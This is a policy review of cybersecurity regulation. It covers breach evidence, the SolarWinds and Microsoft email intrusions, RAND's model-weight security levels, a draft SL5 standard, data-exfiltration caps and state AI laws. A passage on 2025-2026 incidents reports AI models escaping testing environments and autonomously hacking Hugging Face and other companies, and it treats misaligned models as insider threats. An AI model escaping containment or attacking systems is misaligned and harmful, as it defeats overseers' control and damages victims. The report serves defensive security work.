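The NRC has three advantages over the other regulators: it can order a plant to shut down, it oversees only a few dozen sites, and it can define a successful attack precisely. It also needs only a modest number of inspectors. Spending 287 hours on each of about 53 plants takes roughly 15,000 hours a year, the work of eight to nine full-time inspectors, before travel and preparation. A regulator with thousands of companies to check could not give each one the same attention. The office that enforces federal health privacy rules, for example, had only 60 investigators at one point, according to Mitch and colleagues.

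Expertise may be harder to obtain than staff time. NRC can get advice on armed attacks from special forces, but it relies partly on contractors for its cybersecurity inspections. The commissioners have asked staff to assess whether NRC could do that work itself by 2029 and to identify the skills, training and resources it lacks.

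## Whether compliance reduces breaches

The NRC can stage a mock attack on a nuclear plant and record whether the guards defeat it. Researchers studying whether cybersecurity rules work mostly have to rely on real attacks, and no one observes all of those. An ideal experiment would impose a rule on a random half of a large group of similar organisations, then count the successful attacks on both halves for several years. None of the studies below did this, so their results need careful interpretation.

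### Why breach numbers can mislead

Careful organisations tend to comply with rules and to suffer fewer breaches. Suppose a security certificate has no effect, and careful firms have a 1% chance of a serious breach each year while careless firms have a 10% chance. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms will have a breach rate of 1.9% and the others 8.2%. The certificate will appear to cut breaches by 77%.

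The bias can also make security look less effective than it is. Banks spend heavily on security and still suffer many breaches because criminals target them. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows that simple comparisons of security and harm can give spurious results for reasons like these.

A good rule can even increase the number of recorded breaches. If a rule cuts actual breaches from 100 to 70 but also improves monitoring, so that organisations notice 60% of them instead of 30%, the recorded total rises from 30 to 42. A new reporting law can also raise the total by revealing breaches that organisations would otherwise have kept quiet. CSIS's *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?* counts 52 federal reporting requirements in effect or proposed, and every state has a data breach law.

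### Which controls go with fewer attacks

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) is the broadest review of individual controls. It covers 18 studies that compared organisations' security measures with what real attackers did to them. Eleven came from industry, mostly insurance companies and brokers, and seven from academics. The studies' methods differed too much to combine their results, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

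Reducing the "attack surface", the parts of a system an attacker can reach, came first. An organisation can do this by closing unused network connections and switching off services it doesn't need. Installing patches quickly came second.

In one of the studies, the insurance broker Marsh asked companies which controls they had and compared the answers with their insurance claims. The table shows how many times as likely companies that answered "no" were to make a claim as those that answered "yes".

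| Control | Claim likelihood, "no" compared with "yes" |
|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded features) | 5.58 |
| Managing administrators' access | 2.92 |
| Monitoring laptops, servers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multifactor authentication | 1.44 |

Multifactor authentication ranked last among the 11 controls Marsh tested, although Microsoft had found that it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may have introduced it unevenly, or that Marsh's clients faced more capable attackers. A company that requires multifactor authentication only for administrators can truthfully report using it and still leave most of its accounts exposed.

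Marsh tested each control separately, so its figures may also reflect other differences between the companies. Another study in the review illustrates this risk. Among ransomware victims, 69% of those with multifactor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multifactor authentication can't restore files that ransomware has locked, so the companies that used it probably also tended to be better prepared in other ways.

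Woods and Seymour conclude that the evidence doesn't support mandating specific controls, because how well an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Their conclusion about mandates goes further than their data, because the studies compared organisations with and without a control, not organisations with and without a mandate. Researchers had also studied some controls only once or twice, often because outsiders can't detect them with a scan.

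Some of the findings would also be easy to turn into specific rules. The insurer Coalition found that companies using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, and a regulator could ban such software on important systems. Woods and Seymour praise CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws for helping organisations decide what to patch, but federal agencies must meet mandatory deadlines for the flaws it lists. Their review supports writing mandates precisely, because "Require a phishing-resistant login for every account on every application" leaves much less room for poor implementation than "use multifactor authentication".

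Woods and Seymour both list Coalition as an affiliation, and its claims report is one of the 18 studies. They note that the measures that came out best are hard to sell, which somewhat eases the concern about commercial bias. Most of the studies show only correlations, but the two leading measures also have a clear technical explanation, because an attacker can't use a service that is switched off or a flaw that has been fixed.

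The review also includes a survey of Israeli firms about six easy controls, including strong passwords, two-factor logins and up-to-date software. Of the firms that used all six, 42% reported an attack in the previous year, compared with 80% of the others. The firms reported their own controls and attacks, so those with poor monitoring may have missed some attacks.

### Britain's five controls

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, is the closest thing to a large trial of a short prescriptive list. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. For the basic certificate, organisations assess themselves and an outside body verifies the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus, the higher level, adds independent testing. The scheme is voluntary for most organisations, but some government contracts require it.

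In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and called this proof that the scheme improves security. But only about 31,000 organisations held a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. These few volunteers could easily have been more careful than average before they joined.

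An earlier figure of 80% came from a fairer comparison. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) explains that the figure came from comparing certified and uncertified organisations that had the same insurance policy. This removes differences in insurance cover, but the two groups could still differ in size, type of business and attention to security.

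The government also commissioned Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Among the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Certificate holders were also more worried about attacks, rating their concern at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the other organisations. These are opinions and don't show how many attacks succeeded.

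Certificate holders in the survey thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. If so, the scheme itself added little protection, though the controls may have prevented attacks. Pye Tait Consulting warns that these organisations may have been overconfident.

The evaluation also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the five controls dealt with 99% of flaws exploitable over the internet. Woods and Seymour describe a similar result from the same lead researcher in 2019. His team invented four companies and picked 200 known software flaws at random, of which 137 could have affected them. The controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. But the team assumed that the companies installed patches on time, which many real companies don't. Real attackers also choose flaws that suit them rather than picking at random.

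A better clue comes from St James's Place, a wealth management company that requires the businesses in its network to get Cyber Essentials Plus. It reported about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. Self-selection is less of a problem here because the businesses had to take part. However, the figure has no comparison group, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time. If it had given randomly chosen businesses an earlier deadline than the rest, it could have compared the two groups.

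The five controls probably reduce common attacks. They include prompt patching and secure settings, which did well in Woods and Seymour's review, and the insurance and St James's Place figures also suggest a reduction. Nobody has reliably measured how large the reduction is, or how much of it comes from the certificate.

### Comparing two kinds of rule

David Thaw's *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (2014) finds that planning duties and breach-disclosure laws work better together. The finding depends on when each took effect. Hospitals and financial companies already had to follow federal management-based rules when states began to pass disclosure laws, while most other industries had no such rules. Thaw treats the disclosure laws as "directive", or roughly prescriptive, because many of them exempt encrypted data, which gives companies a strong reason to encrypt it.

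Thaw used a database, compiled largely by volunteers, with 2,107 relevant US breach reports from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 810 came from healthcare and finance and 1,297 from other industries. There were few reports until the middle of 2004, but the number then rose for about four years as more states passed laws and organisations learned of their duty to report. It fell from the middle of 2008, which he attributes to better security.

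The fall was nearly four times as steep in the other industries as in healthcare and finance. Thaw argues that hospitals and banks had less room to improve because the federal rules had already led them to prevent many breaches. On this basis, he estimates that combining the two kinds of rule may be up to four times as effective as the state laws alone. The difference could also suggest that the federal rules had held hospitals and banks back, though Thaw does not read it that way.

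That estimate depends on his assumption that both groups had the same incentives and resources to improve. A slow decline could also mean that hospitals and banks were slower to fix their problems. The other industries started with more reports, so their line would have been steeper even if reports had fallen by the same percentage in both groups. The decline in healthcare and finance wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the data don't firmly establish that those industries improved at all after 2008.

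Thaw acknowledges that the ratio changes if he moves the starting date of the decline, though the line for healthcare and finance was always shallower. He also accepts that the database may be biased.

Companies usually don't have to report the loss of a laptop if it was encrypted. Encryption could therefore reduce the number of reports even if companies lost just as many laptops. It protects the data on those laptops, but fewer reports of lost laptops don't mean that fewer hackers are getting in.

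Thaw's interviews with nine security chiefs suggest that the state laws changed behaviour. Five of them brought up the laws without being asked. One, at a healthcare company, had encrypted 40,000 laptops in a very short time. A healthcare security chief also said that investment had moved "essentially to crypto" and away from defences against sophisticated network attacks. The interviews are good evidence that a specific legal incentive can redirect a security budget, but the breach data are much weaker evidence that either kind of rule reduced break-ins.

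### What perfect compliance leaves open

Researchers who tested payment card scanners found that a shop could get a certificate without meeting the industry's standard. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined how an organisation can follow every word of a standard and still be insecure. For *Compliance Cautions*, they read three documents line by line: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card standard, and one of NERC's standards for the electricity grid.

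Researchers found 148 weaknesses in the three standards, with 81 in the tax rules, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid standard. Four experts who had worked with the standards then reviewed 49 of these, including all the most serious ones. They confirmed 36, called ten plausible and rejected three. They confirmed only one of the nine grid findings they reviewed, partly because NERC's other standards help to cover the gaps. The evidence of weaknesses is therefore much stronger for the tax and card rules than for the grid standard.

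Some requirements made security worse. The tax rules required organisations to make staff change their passwords regularly, a practice that OMB later told federal agencies to drop. Other requirements were too weak. The grid standard required companies to keep logs for only 90 days, although skilled intruders can stay hidden for years. Until the next version, the card standard applied only to the part of a network that held card data, so a company could pass with no security anywhere else.

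Some checks in the card standard also applied only if a company had installed a particular optional control, so a company could avoid failing them by not installing it. An expert who had helped write the grid standards described a similar problem with NERC's fines. NERC could fine companies for violations they found and reported themselves, which gave them a reason not to look.

Stevens and colleagues note that auditors certified the retailer Target under the card standard in September 2013, two months before it suffered a large data breach. Neither one breach nor a list of 148 weaknesses shows that the standard is useless. The team didn't count the weaknesses that the standards had removed or measure how often attackers exploited the ones that remained. Their audit is most useful for improving the wording of rules.

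More recent work on the grid standards doesn't measure breaches either. *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 22 professionals who had written, followed or audited the standards. They considered the standards important for security but complained about outdated requirements, heavy paperwork and inconsistent auditors.

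### SolarWinds: a trusted update

Most of this evidence is about ordinary criminals. Cyber Essentials is explicitly meant to stop common attacks from the internet. Insurance claims usually follow a loss the victim has noticed, so a spy who quietly copies files may never cause one. For attacks by states, the best public evidence comes from investigations of individual break-ins.

Russia's foreign intelligence service carried out the SolarWinds attack, according to FindKnowDo's *GAO Examines Federal Response to Cybersecurity Incidents*. Potomac Officers Club's *GAO Reports on Federal Agencies' Response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange Breaches* says the intruders had entered the company's network by January 2019. They hid malicious code in an update to Orion, which many agencies used to manage their networks, and SolarWinds then signed the update as genuine. Agencies that followed good security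 practice by checking the signature and installing the update promptly therefore let the intruders in.

FISMA's controls did not stop the SolarWinds attack, which a private security company, FireEye, discovered in December 2020. Poor logging made the damage harder to assess. Six agencies couldn't produce and keep enough data to work out what had happened on their networks, according to GAO findings quoted by House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). In SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange*, an official described log retention as a particular challenge for investigators. Six months after the discovery, several agencies still hadn't finished their response.

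Better logs would have helped agencies find and remove the intruders, but they wouldn't have kept the bad update out, which depended mainly on SolarWinds' own security. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company of overstating its security practices. The Hacker News reports that in November 2025 the commission, the company and its security chief jointly asked a court to dismiss the case.

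### The 2023 theft of government email

In the second case, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft key to get into email accounts. After someone logs in to an email service, the service gives their browser a *token*, a digital pass that lets them read their mail without logging in again. Microsoft signs its tokens with secret keys so that its servers can recognise them, and Storm-0558 used the stolen key to sign its own tokens. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let the tokens open business and government mailboxes too.

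The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Strong login security didn't help because the intruders didn't need to log in as the victims. Even a phishing-resistant hardware key can't protect an account if an attacker can forge the pass that the server issues after login.

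The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023. The next day, an alert the department had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert searched a log of access to individual mailboxes. Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The alert had given false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft had not noticed the theft of its key, and it took another ten days to discover that the intruders were using forged tokens.

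Logging was therefore decisive in detecting the attack, yet two months later the department was still in the lowest tier of OMB's logging mandate. Its tier didn't reflect that it had the one log it needed, or staff who would act on an unusual alert. The case supports the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendation that cloud companies be required to provide important logs at no extra charge, but it also shows that a low compliance score can reveal little about an agency's ability to catch a particular attack.

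| | SolarWinds | Microsoft email |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or inadequate | Logs at six agencies; security at the supplier | Timely retirement of an old key; separation of consumer and business tokens |
| Present but no help | Signed updates, promptly installed | Passwords and multifactor authentication |
| Decisive in detecting it | An investigation by a private company | A mailbox log and an alert written by the victim |

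The board concluded that the Microsoft intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. It also called for updates to FedRAMP and for special reviews of approved cloud services after serious incidents. This is reason to doubt that FedRAMP's routine checks were enough for a service that so many agencies depended on.

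Both investigations examined successful attacks, so they can't show how often the same controls stop state attackers. An agency may never learn that a foreign spy tried to get in and gave up. Investigators also know where to look after an attack, which can make the missing safeguard seem more obvious than it was.

Retiring the old signing key on time is the clearest example of a safeguard that a specific rule could have required. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed because of technical difficulties. A rule could set a maximum age for such keys, and an inspector could easily check the dates. If Microsoft's servers had stopped accepting the key on schedule, the forged tokens would not have worked in 2023. But Microsoft still didn't know in March 2024 how the intruders got the key, so the intruders might have stolen its replacement too.

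## What model-weight security levels specify, and what developers have adopted

In 2024 RAND listed 38 attack methods that could be used to steal an AI model's weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. RAND's security levels are meant to set out which defences a developer needs against each kind of attacker.

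RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. For each attack method, experts estimated the chance that a single operation by each class of attacker would succeed against an ordinary technology company with basic defences. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Bribery scores 1 for amateurs, 4 for criminal groups and 5 for the most capable states. Getting a spy hired scores 1 for criminal groups but 5 for those states. Even at a score of 1, repeated attempts can be likely to succeed, since five independent attempts with a 20% chance each have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

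RAND calls its five classes of attacker operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5).

| Attacker | Examples | Level | What a system at that level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic attacks |
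| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | SL4 | Likely stop most of these operations |
| OC5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | SL5 | Plausibly stop most of these operations |

The classes describe operations rather than the countries that run them. The leading states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

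### Two meanings of "SL3"

RAND defines each level by a result, but also lists benchmark controls that it estimates a system would need to achieve it. A law that simply required "SL3" could therefore be read as an outcome standard, requiring that criminal groups and rogue employees be unable to take the weights, or as a prescriptive mandate, requiring the developer to have every control on the list.

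A company could satisfy one reading and fail the other. If it installs every listed control but overlooks an old copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can take that copy. Another company might stop the same thief with a design that RAND didn't list.

RAND warns against treating the lists as law, saying that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions rather than replace them. A legislature that adopted the lists would also adopt the older rules they contain. The SL2 list gives the example of making staff change their passwords every several months, a practice that OMB had already told federal agencies to drop. The SL3 list includes the 110 requirements that US defence contractors must meet, and the SL4 list includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP's highest baseline.

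If RAND's security levels are read as outcome standards, they have the same problem Dempsey found in other cybersecurity rules. Words such as "likely" and "most" don't set a failure rate, and RAND doesn't provide a pass-or-fail test. Like the NRC's design basis threat, the levels define protection by the type of attacker, but the NRC also specifies what counts as a successful attack and tests defenses with mock attacks.

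### From criminal groups to top state operations

Each level includes all the controls below it. The table gives a selection from the top three.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | A few centrally managed places, on dedicated machines | A physically separate set-up with tightly controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that cannot output the weights |
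| Access | Software interfaces that make copying difficult | Specialised hardware for every outside connection | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Testing | An elite outside team, given employee credentials | A team with experience of foreign intelligence services | Also an in-house search for unknown software flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

SL3 mainly addresses threats from insiders, and from outsiders who have taken over an insider's account. Even authorised staff should not be able to read the weights directly. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make copies, and that changes to sensitive code should need approval from two people. Some of its experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

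At SL4, the developer can no longer trust ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, because state attackers may know of many flaws that nobody else has found. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported *confidential computing*, in which a protected part of the processor decrypts the weights and releases only the model's answers. In mid-2024 the technology was not ready for this use, and versions for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access.

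The layers of defence are meant to work independently, so that each would keep the weights safe if all the others failed. If an attacker has a 50% chance of defeating any one layer, and defeating one doesn't help against another, the chance of defeating them all is 25% with two layers, 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. The chance would be much higher if the attacker bribed an administrator who controls several layers.

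RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. The higher levels are also much more expensive and reduce productivity much more. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto product decisions. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

### A draft standard for the top level

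The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, is trying to turn the highest level, SL5, into a standard that companies can implement. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, written as an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. The overlay covers 43 controls in 10 families. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

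The draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. Its attacker is the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The design works roughly as follows:

1. The developer trains and runs its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world.
2. Within that network, the weights stay in *weight enclaves*, each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there.
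3. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Anything larger has to travel on encrypted physical media.
4. Two people must be present in the secure area at all times, and electromagnetic shielding keeps signals from leaking out.

This arrangement would be hard to combine with a public chatbot. The main intended user is a company whose models do much of its AI research and are therefore worth more inside the company than as products. Unlike RAND's 2024 levels, the draft aims to protect models from tampering and sabotage as well as theft.

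Some of the necessary equipment does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks. A developer has to request such features years before it can buy the chips. Training one model across several distant sites may also be impractical if large data transfers have to go by road or air.

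The draft is far from finished as a legal standard. It covers only part of SL5 and doesn't yet set the limit on outbound data. Like SP 800-53, it leaves some values for each organisation to choose. A company's security chief would certify the company's buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list the value of that self-certification as an open question, along with whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

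### Limiting how much data can leave

Many of these controls need an expert to judge whether they work. A cap on outbound data is easier to check, because an inspector can measure the capacity of the connection. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the only link out of the building can carry one megabit (a million bits) per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

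A thief who used the link's full capacity would need three months to copy the weights, which gives the developer time to notice. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that limiting outbound data is attractive because, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that through its connections, however clever the attack.

The 93-day figure applies only if the thief wants a perfect copy. RAND notes that models still work fairly well when each weight is cut to 4 bits, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, the two reductions together would shrink one terabyte to 62.5 gigabytes, which a thief could upload in under six days. RAND therefore recommends assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the stored size. *Aggressive Compression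 Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) still calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

A much lower cap would restore the margin but also restrict the service. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves each year to about 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, or an average of 13 kilobits per second. If a word takes up six bytes, the model could send about 260 words per second to all its users combined. That might be enough for a small research group, but a popular chatbot would need far more.

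Compression can help the defender because text is generally easier to compress than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also proposes a layered system in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests allowing a message out only if it matches an incoming request. It also reports that Anthropic already limits outbound data.

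A regulator would still have to choose the limit, and RAND's examples vary widely. For researchers who run their own code at SL3, RAND suggests a total of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. It also suggests that each researcher might get one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could remove 60% of a one-terabyte model in a year. The isolated network at SL5 has a limit of 50 gigabytes a month, which is also 60% a year, though several people would have to approve each removal. The rule must also specify whether the limit applies to each data centre or to all of them combined. If 20 data centres each had a separate 5% allowance, a thief with access to all of them could take the whole model by removing a different twentieth from each.

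RAND's experts argued heatedly over these caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A cap that barely affects a research cluster could shut down a public service, which helps explain the disagreement.

Even a strict cap on outbound data doesn't stop a thief from carrying out a disk, or protect copies of the weights stored elsewhere. It also doesn't stop an intruder from altering the model, which requires sending data in, or prevent distillation, which uses the model's ordinary answers.

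### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A cap also cannot protect a research idea that fits in a single sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, but a stolen technique could improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computers and staff to use it.

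Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts to identify 44 ways such ideas could leak, including conference talks and casual conversation. Their five "insight security levels" match the same five classes of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, meaning each person knows only part of the secret. The measures at the top two levels include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and would probably slow their work more than protecting weights does.

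The study calls these levels "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Each level is an estimate of what it would take to protect a particular idea from a particular attacker, and the levels don't specify which ideas deserve protection. A company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its ideas. A legal mandate would need some other basis for these choices, especially since publishing a technique can benefit the public.

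### What the developers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This made security a condition of training or deploying those models. The essay *responsible scaling policy v3*, by someone who developed the idea of such policies with the evaluation group METR in 2023, says that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that has said it can't safely train its next model without better security has a strong reason to improve it.

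Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reorganised the policy in February around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work and published risk reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same structure. A roadmap is a weaker commitment than a condition, because a company can miss a roadmap date and train the model anyway.

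GovAI, a research organisation, gives the change a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than maintain commitments it won't meet, but it worries that other developers will use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It welcomes the roadmap and risk reports for making the company more transparent, but says they rely largely on self-reporting.

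Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less to begin with. He wrote that DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 is not designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI, he wrote, had not committed to any concrete security measure or benchmark, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was judging version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework and the second version of OpenAI's, so his criticism may not apply to later versions.

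Outsiders have publicly checked little of this. Anthropic's current policy provides for external review of its risk reports, but reviewing a report does not test whether the weights can be stolen. The disputed RAND assessments, which reportedly put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3, come closest to an independent rating. Anthropic could not easily claim SL4, because its August report left out the kind of state attacker that SL4 is meant to withstand.

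Developers have at least taken part in planning for stronger protection. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for their contributions, but say that these people don't necessarily endorse the whole document. Their contributions also don't commit any company to building an SL5 facility.

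### Break-ins and copying in 2025 and 2026

Known incidents include attacks on AI companies and attacks by their models. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #78*. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that the models had broken out of a testing environment. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

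These escapes matter for weight security because a model that can get out of a test environment might also help to copy itself or another model. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. They expect many defences against states to work against such a model too, but their first draft includes no controls designed specifically for it.

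People have also broken in, as Hacktron's researchers did at OpenAI, but distillation doesn't require a break-in. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the campaigns US agencies warned about involved six China-based companies and targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. A developer at SL5 could suffer the same loss if it still sold access to its model.

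No frontier developer is known to have lost its weights in any of these cases. That is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the attacks by top state actors they knew about had never become public.

### Can any system stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Past breaches of several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and Iran's nuclear programme support their doubt, since all of these targets had invested heavily in security. States can also reuse their tools. A previously unknown flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less. Isolating a network doesn't guarantee its security either, because RAND's list of attack methods includes digital access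 to networks that have no outside connection.

At the other extreme, some experts thought that the SL3 controls would be enough against everyone. RAND took a position between the two. It said that no one could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 would disconnect the system from the internet for most purposes and use equipment that does not yet exist. RAND claims only that such a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations.

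Nevo proposes a government programme lasting two to three years to address the shortage of technology. Agencies would fund more secure chips and software, help screen staff, and build a small prototype data centre before a full-scale one, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Every quarter, US intelligence and military hackers would test important AI systems by attacking them, using unknown flaws, physical break-ins and insider credentials. He argues that developing these tools doesn't slow AI down, because the country can decide later whether to use them.

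Nobody can promise a perfect defence, as the sceptics say, and a law that demanded one would be impossible to obey. But this is a weaker argument against trying, because a data cap can limit the loss even after an intruder gets in, and a defence that fails against the top operations may still stop the more common OC4 operations. Nobody has built and tested an SL5 data centre, so both sides are relying on predictions. Nevo's quarterly attacks would provide much better evidence than either side has now.

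### When the attackers improve

RAND's experts scored attackers as they were in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores could change substantially. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in particular. Defenders can use AI too, but he thinks they will often adopt it more slowly because they have to evaluate new tools, get approval and coordinate their use. A frontier developer has some advantage because it can try its newest model on its own code before outsiders have access.

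Better attack tools would change the control lists. RAND generally placed a control at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for the attack method the control blocks. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for criminal groups and all weaker attackers, but higher for states. If AI raised a criminal group's score for one of these methods from 1 to 2, RAND's approach would move the matching control from SL4 down to SL3. A law that had copied the 2024 list would still leave that control at SL4.

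A law that defined SL3 as protection from criminal groups would become stricter as those groups improved. A developer could then fall out of compliance without changing anything, and might not know it until an attack succeeded. Defining the attacker by skill and resources, as RAND formally does, would keep the requirement more stable, but as criminals improved, more of them could mount the attacks now associated with states. That definition also becomes harder to apply when software can do some of the work of the 1,000 experts in the SL5 draft.

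## What laws and bills require of AI developers

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to publish a plan that covers the security of its model weights and then to follow it. These are management-based rules, which do not specify a class of attacker that the developer must keep out or a list of safeguards, such as RAND's, that it must adopt. The European Union has a hybrid rule, in which the developer names the attackers it means to stop and then works from a list of safeguards. Congress is considering several proposals but has not passed any.

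### California: publish a plan and follow it

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Most of its duties apply to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that had revenue above $500 million the year before.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

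This clause covers tampering, which RAND's study left out, but it doesn't name any attacker or safeguard, or set a minimum level of security. A company could comply by describing and implementing an isolated network with two-person approval for every copy of the weights, or by describing and implementing passwords and annual training.

The word "unreleased" is also unclear, because the law doesn't define it. It probably covers a model that customers use through the developer's servers, since the developer hasn't released the weights. On a narrower reading, it would cover only models not yet on sale.

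Each specific promise in a framework works like a prescriptive mandate that the company has written for itself. A specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, as with contractors' statements to the government, so a cautious lawyer would rather promise "appropriate access controls" than two-person approval. A company can also weaken a promise, as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

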